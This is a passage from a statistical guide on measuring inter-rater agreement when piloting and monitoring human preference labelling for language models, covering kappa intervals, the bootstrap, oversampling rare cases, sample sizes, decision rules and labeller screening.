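In the earlier comparison of a new model with a baseline, two labellers agreed on 88 wins for the new model and 2 for the baseline. They disagreed on the other 10, with each labeller favouring the new model in 5. Kappa was 0.23, and the simple formula gives a margin of ±0.45. That margin is too wide because the formula treats p_e as fixed. A batch that happens to contain more exceptions to the new model's usual win tends to have both a lower p_o and a lower p_e, and the two changes partly cancel. Fleiss, Cohen and Everitt (1969), in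 *Large Sample Standard Errors of Kappa and Weighted Kappa*, found that the formulas then in print seemed to overestimate the error, and derived valid ones.

Cantor (1996), in *Sample-Size Calculations for Cohen's Kappa*, writes the standard error of kappa for two labels as √(Q/N), where N is the number of pairs and Q depends on kappa and on each labeller's label shares. With balanced labels and a kappa of 0.5, Q is 0.75 and the margins are the same as in the table above. For the skewed example, Q is about 2.7 and the margin at 100 pairs is ±0.32, so kappa could be anywhere from −0.09 to 0.56.

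In practice, resampling is easier and works for any coefficient. This method, called the bootstrap, has four steps:

1. Draw N pairs at random from the pilot's N pairs, putting each one back after drawing it, so that some appear twice and others not at all. Keep all the labels for a pair together.
2. Calculate the coefficient for this new batch.
3. Repeat a few thousand times.
4. Discard the lowest 2.5% and the highest 2.5% of the results. The rest span the 95% interval.

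For the skewed example, the bootstrap gives an interval of roughly −0.07 to 0.54. The interval is asymmetric around the estimate, which a formula with a single margin of error can't show. But the bootstrap adds no information to the original batch. That batch has only two pairs on which both labellers preferred the baseline, so about 13% of the resampled batches contain none.

Developers who rely on standard software should check which formula it uses for the standard error of Fleiss' kappa. Gwet argues in *Large-Sample Variance of Fleiss Generalized Kappa* (2020) that a widely used formula, which the statistics package SPSS adopted, is valid only for testing whether there is any agreement beyond chance. In his simulation with seven labellers, "95%" intervals built from it contained the true value only 56–60% of the time, compared with 93–95% for intervals from his corrected formula. Geijer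 and colleagues recommend the bootstrap for Fleiss' kappa and point to a script by Zapf, Castell and colleagues in *Measuring inter-rater reliability for nominal data* (2016).

### Adding rare cases to a skewed batch

Labelling more random pairs is an inefficient way to study exceptions. Quadrupling the skewed batch to 400 pairs would cut the margin to ±0.16 but add only about six more pairs on which the labellers agree in favour of the baseline.

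AgreeStat's *Cohen's Kappa Paradoxes Make Sample Size Calculation Impossible* claims that, for two labellers, some pattern of labels will give kappa a standard error above 0.3 however large the batch is. This is true, but the title overstates the consequence, because the worst pattern has to become more lopsided as the batch grows. For any fixed label shares and kappa, the standard error still shrinks with batch size. The developer should plan around the expected number of rare labels as well as the number of pairs.

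A better design takes extra pairs from a group in which exceptions are likely. Suppose the developer expects the baseline to do best on coding prompts, which make up 10% of production. The pilot takes 100 coding pairs and 100 others, and the labellers' splits run equally in both directions:

| | Both prefer new model | Split | Both prefer baseline | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Other prompts | 92 | 8 | 0 | −0.04 |
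| Coding prompts | 52 | 28 | 20 | 0.38 |
| All 200 pairs, added together | 144 | 36 | 20 | 0.42 |
| Weighted to the production mix, per 100 | 88 | 10 | 2 | 0.23 |

The last row is 0.9 times the first plus 0.1 times the second, which recovers the original skewed table. Its margin is about ±0.15, compared with ±0.23 for 200 pairs drawn at random. The developer also has 48 coding pairs on which at least one person preferred the baseline, enough to look for a pattern.

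*Assessing Agreement Using Cohen's Kappa* warns that adding rare cases raises kappa, so the third row is the one to avoid. The labellers' verdicts are the same in the last two rows, but a report that gave 0.42 without mentioning the extra coding pairs would give readers a kappa nearly twice what they should expect in production. The report should give each group's size, how the developer chose it and its share of production.

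### Published sample sizes

Most published guidance answers a slightly different question, which is how many pairs a developer needs to show that kappa exceeds some minimum. Sim and Wright (2005), in *The kappa statistic in reliability studies*, offer sample-size guidance with examples from musculoskeletal research. Bujang and Baharum (2017), in *Guidelines of the minimum sample size requirements for Cohen's Kappa*, found the earlier guide's range of cases limited and published longer tables. These are some of their figures for two evenly balanced labels:

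| Minimum to rule out | True kappa | Pairs for an 80% chance of success | Pairs for a 90% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 29 | 38 |
| 0.3 | 0.5 | 169 | 222 |
| 0.5 | 0.6 | 563 | 742 |
| 0.5 | 0.7 | 133 | 171 |
| 0.5 | 0.8 | 54 | 68 |

A study can look well planned and still be too small. The 29 pairs in the first row are enough to show that labellers do better than chance, but few developers would start production on that evidence alone.

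For a minimum kappa of 0.3 and a true kappa of 0.5, Bujang and Baharum give 169 pairs and Cantor gives 131. The numbers differ because Cantor tests only whether kappa is above the minimum, while Bujang and Baharum also test whether it is below. Skew affects the number of pairs more than this choice of test does. If one label made up 90% of each labeller's choices, Cantor's values of Q would raise the 169 to about 420.

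Klie and colleagues suggest at least 500 items as a rule of thumb, for an expected agreement of 0.8 and a margin of ±0.05. Agreement on preference labels rarely reaches 0.8. At a kappa of 0.5, the same margin would require about 1,150 pairs, but few pilots need an estimate that precise. Rotondi's *Sample Size Estimation Functions for Studies of Interobserver Agreement* provides free software that calculates the sample size for a planned test or confidence interval, with two to six labellers.

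### Running the pilot

Klie and colleagues recommend including as many difficult and borderline pairs as possible in a pilot batch, because they expose gaps in the rubric early. But such a batch gives a poor estimate of agreement in production. The simplest solution is to use hard pairs while drafting the rubric, then measure agreement in rounds drawn from the production mix.

Klie and colleagues also suggest that experts or project managers try the task first, followed by the intended labellers. The labellers' trial is essential because the people who wrote a rubric can fill its gaps from memory. Two of them may therefore reach a high kappa that disappears when other people use the same rubric.

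A measured round can then follow this procedure:

1. Choose the coefficient, the treatment of ties and the minimum acceptable value before anyone labels.
2. Draw pairs at random from the production mix, plus any extra group of rare cases, which the developer records separately.
3. Randomise which response appears first, and store the verdicts in a form that identifies the response.
4. Give the pairs to the intended labellers, under production conditions and at production pay. They should not discuss the pairs until everyone has finished.
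5. Repeat about 20 pairs for each labeller after a delay, with the responses in reverse order.
6. Calculate agreement overall, for each criterion and for each type of prompt, with intervals.
7. Discuss the disagreements with the labellers, look for their causes as described earlier, and revise the rubric.
8. Test the revised rubric on fresh pairs.

Twenty repeated pairs give only a rough estimate of one labeller's consistency. If a labeller gives the same answer both times on 17 of them, the margin of error is about 16 percentage points either way. Ten labellers with 20 repeats each give a useful average, but individual results are good only for spotting extreme cases. The developer can also use the time each pair takes in the pilot to budget for production.

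The breakdown by criterion in step 6 can reverse the conclusion drawn from the overall kappa. In the study of a chemistry assistant described earlier, the overall Fleiss' kappa was 0.54, but the values for the four individual criteria average only about 0.3. Granqvist and colleagues explain that the overall kappa was higher because they pooled all the criteria into one list, and the criteria differed in how often people gave each score.

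### Why the second round needs fresh pairs

Labellers remember what they decided in a discussion. Suppose two people agree on 70 of 100 pairs, then discuss the other 30 and settle them all. If they label the same 100 pairs again and remember every outcome, their raw agreement is 100%, even if nobody changed the rubric. Their agreement on new pairs might still be 70%.

Retesting only the disputed pairs exaggerates the gain in agreement, even if the labellers don't remember the pairs. Suppose each labeller makes random mistakes, equally often on every pair, and the two agree 75% of the time. If they relabelled the disputed pairs with no memory of them, agreement on those pairs would rise from 0% to about 75%. The whole increase would come from choosing pairs on which one of them had just made a mistake.

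The experiment by Lee and colleagues, described earlier, showed the same problem. Old pairs are still useful for checking whether a labeller has understood a new rule, but they shouldn't count towards the decision to start production.

Fresh pairs add sampling error. With 100 pairs in each round, a rise in kappa from 0.4 to 0.6 has a margin of error of about ±0.24, so it could be due to chance. The margin falls to ±0.17 with 200 pairs in each round.

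### Deciding when to start

Suppose a developer plans to buy three labels per pair, take the majority and accept at most 10% wrong labels. Under the simple model used earlier to set thresholds, this requires a kappa of at least 0.37. That figure is optimistic, so the developer sets the minimum at 0.40 and writes down a rule before the pilot begins:

- If the lower end of the 95% interval is at least 0.40, start production.
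- If the upper end is below 0.40, revise the rubric or rethink the task.
- If the interval includes 0.40, read the disagreements. If they show a pattern, revise the rubric and test it on fresh pairs. If they don't, add 200 more pairs under the same rubric, once only, and recalculate from all of them.

In the first round, each of 100 pairs gets two labels, and the two agree on 68 pairs. The labels are balanced, so kappa is 0.36, with an interval from 0.18 to 0.54. In 19 of the 32 disagreements, one response answered immediately and the other asked the user a question first. The rubric has no rule for this, so the developer adds one: prefer the response that asks, but only if a wrong guess would waste the user's time.

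The second round uses 200 fresh pairs, and the labels agree on 160. Kappa is 0.60, with an interval from 0.49 to 0.71, so production can start. Kappa rose by 0.24, with a margin of error of ±0.21, so agreement probably improved, though practice may have helped as well as the new rule.

If the labels had agreed on only 150 of the 200 pairs, kappa would have been 0.50 and the interval 0.38 to 0.62. If the disagreements had no clear pattern, the developer would add the extra 200 pairs. If agreement stayed at 75%, the interval would narrow to 0.42 to 0.58 and production could start.

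This rule is demanding, because the true kappa has to be well above the minimum for a batch to pass reliably:

| True kappa | Chance that a batch of 200 pairs passes |
|---|---|
| 0.40 | 4% |
| 0.50 | 40% |
| 0.60 | 93% |

A developer who expects a kappa near 0.5 should therefore plan for 400 pairs or more from the start. The number of rounds also needs a limit. Based on the table, if the true kappa is 0.40 and five revisions change nothing, at least one of five batches still has about an 18% chance of passing. Three rounds is a reasonable limit before the developer considers a larger change to the task.

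The interval rule can't detect a habit that all the labellers share, so a few pairs with known answers belong in the pilot too.

### If agreement stays low

When two or three revisions have failed, further rules may only make the rubric longer. The developer then has five main options.

| Change | When it makes sense |
|---|---|
| Narrow the question | Labellers weigh several qualities differently, and the project needs only one of them |
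| Split the criteria | Agreement is good on some criteria and poor on others |
| Allow ties | Labellers often reverse their own choices and see little difference between the responses |
| Change the labellers | The mistakes come from carelessness or missing expertise |
| Keep the disagreement | Each labeller is consistent, and the project wants to know what different people prefer |

In OpenAI's 2019 project, Ziegler and colleagues first asked labellers to rate texts from 1 to 10, which could in principle give more information than a choice between texts. But two good labellers often used the scale differently, which made it hard to judge anyone's performance. When most scores were 7 or 8, a labeller could also pass the quality checks with a simple strategy. The team switched to asking which of four texts was best.

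A developer can also narrow the work by starting with only some of the prompts. Lyu and colleagues collected four labels per pair in *HREF* and measured how often one person's label matched the most common label among the other three. The rate was 74.3% for reasoning about numbers but 59.5% for open questions, with ties allowed. A developer with similar results could begin production on numerical reasoning while still working on open questions, as long as the final dataset's documentation mentions the difference in agreement.

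Replacing labellers is the most tempting option and the easiest to misuse, because removing everyone who disagrees with the majority also removes people with unusual tastes. Keeping the disagreement requires several labels per pair and a training method that can use them.

### How earlier projects tested labellers

Researchers more often publish how they screened labellers than how they piloted a rubric. Lyu and colleagues tested 50 candidates, required them to label at least nine out of ten easy pairs correctly, and recruited 16. Someone guessing at random would pass about 1% of the time, while someone who is right on 95% of such pairs would pass 91% of the time, so the test is good at excluding people who don't read the responses. But it can't show whether the rest will agree on close pairs, and the recruits' agreement on open questions suggests that they often didn't.

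For InstructGPT, OpenAI tested candidates on harder material. Researchers compared candidates' rankings of model responses and judgements of whether text was sensitive with their own, using a flexible cut-off of 75% agreement for each. Candidates also wrote answers to sensitive prompts, which the researchers graded, and reported which topics and cultural groups they felt able to judge. The final selection was partly subjective. Labellers in the separate group that skipped this screening later agreed with one another slightly more often than the screened labellers did. These figures provide no evidence that screening raised agreement, though the two groups may not have compared equally hard pairs.

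Ziegler and colleagues gave their labelling company written instructions and about 100 example comparisons. A few trusted labellers learned the task first and judged a large pool of items. The company used items on which several of them agreed as controls, mixing them into the work of a larger group of freelancers and removing freelancers who did badly. But the researchers measured their own agreement with the labellers only afterwards, on 100 items per task, and found the gap shown in the earlier table of OpenAI's figures. Labelling the same items before production would have revealed the gap in time to revise the instructions.

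Klie and colleagues examined 591 papers that introduced text datasets. Of those that used human labellers, 22% mentioned a pilot, 18% mentioned training, and about half reported agreement, but none gave a confidence interval for it. The true share that ran a pilot is probably higher than 22%, because some researchers run one without mentioning it. When researchers measured agreement on a subset of the data, the median subset had 200 items, and more than a quarter of the subsets had 100 or fewer. One person classified all the papers, which were published before 2023 and cover many tasks besides preferences, so the figures are only a rough guide to current preference projects.

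### Overlap during production

A pilot batch measures agreement among the current labellers on the current responses. Labellers then gain practice, tire or develop shortcuts. New people join, and the developer may start using responses from a newer model. Continuing to give some comparisons to more than one labeller can reveal some of these changes.

In Ziegler and colleagues' project, five people labelled 5% of the items, which added 20% to the number of labels. A second label on the same items would add only 5%. Double-labelling is enough to follow agreement over time, but it is slow to show changes. Suppose a project labels 2,000 pairs a week and double-labels 100 of them. If kappa is normally 0.60, one week's estimate has a margin of error of about ±0.16, so a fall to 0.50 could easily go unnoticed. A running estimate over four weeks has a margin of about ±0.08.

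Label shares react faster because they use every label. With 2,000 labels a week, the share favouring the longer response has a margin of error of about 2 percentage points, so a steady move from 52% to 60% would be obvious within a week or two. The move might reflect a change in the responses rather than the labellers, so it is a reason to look at examples before concluding that there is a fault.

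Overlap can't detect a change that affects all labellers in the same way, because they continue to agree. When Ziegler and colleagues were still collecting ratings, scores tended to drift during training as labellers adjusted to the model's changing output. The developer can catch this kind of drift by mixing some pilot pairs into later batches and comparing the new verdicts with the old ones. Ideally, the labellers who judge these pairs have not seen them before.

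These control pairs need to look like the other pairs. Ziegler and colleagues' control items came from the original model, so labellers could in principle tell them apart once training had changed the model's style. A labeller who recognises a test can take extra care with it and rush the rest. Adding recent pairs with settled labels to the control set every few weeks reduces this risk.

If the overlap shows a real fall in agreement, the developer should pause labelling on the affected type of prompt and run a small pilot on it, as before production. The developer should also store each label with the version of the rubric that applied when the labeller gave it, so that a correction requires relabelling only the pairs that the changed rule affects.
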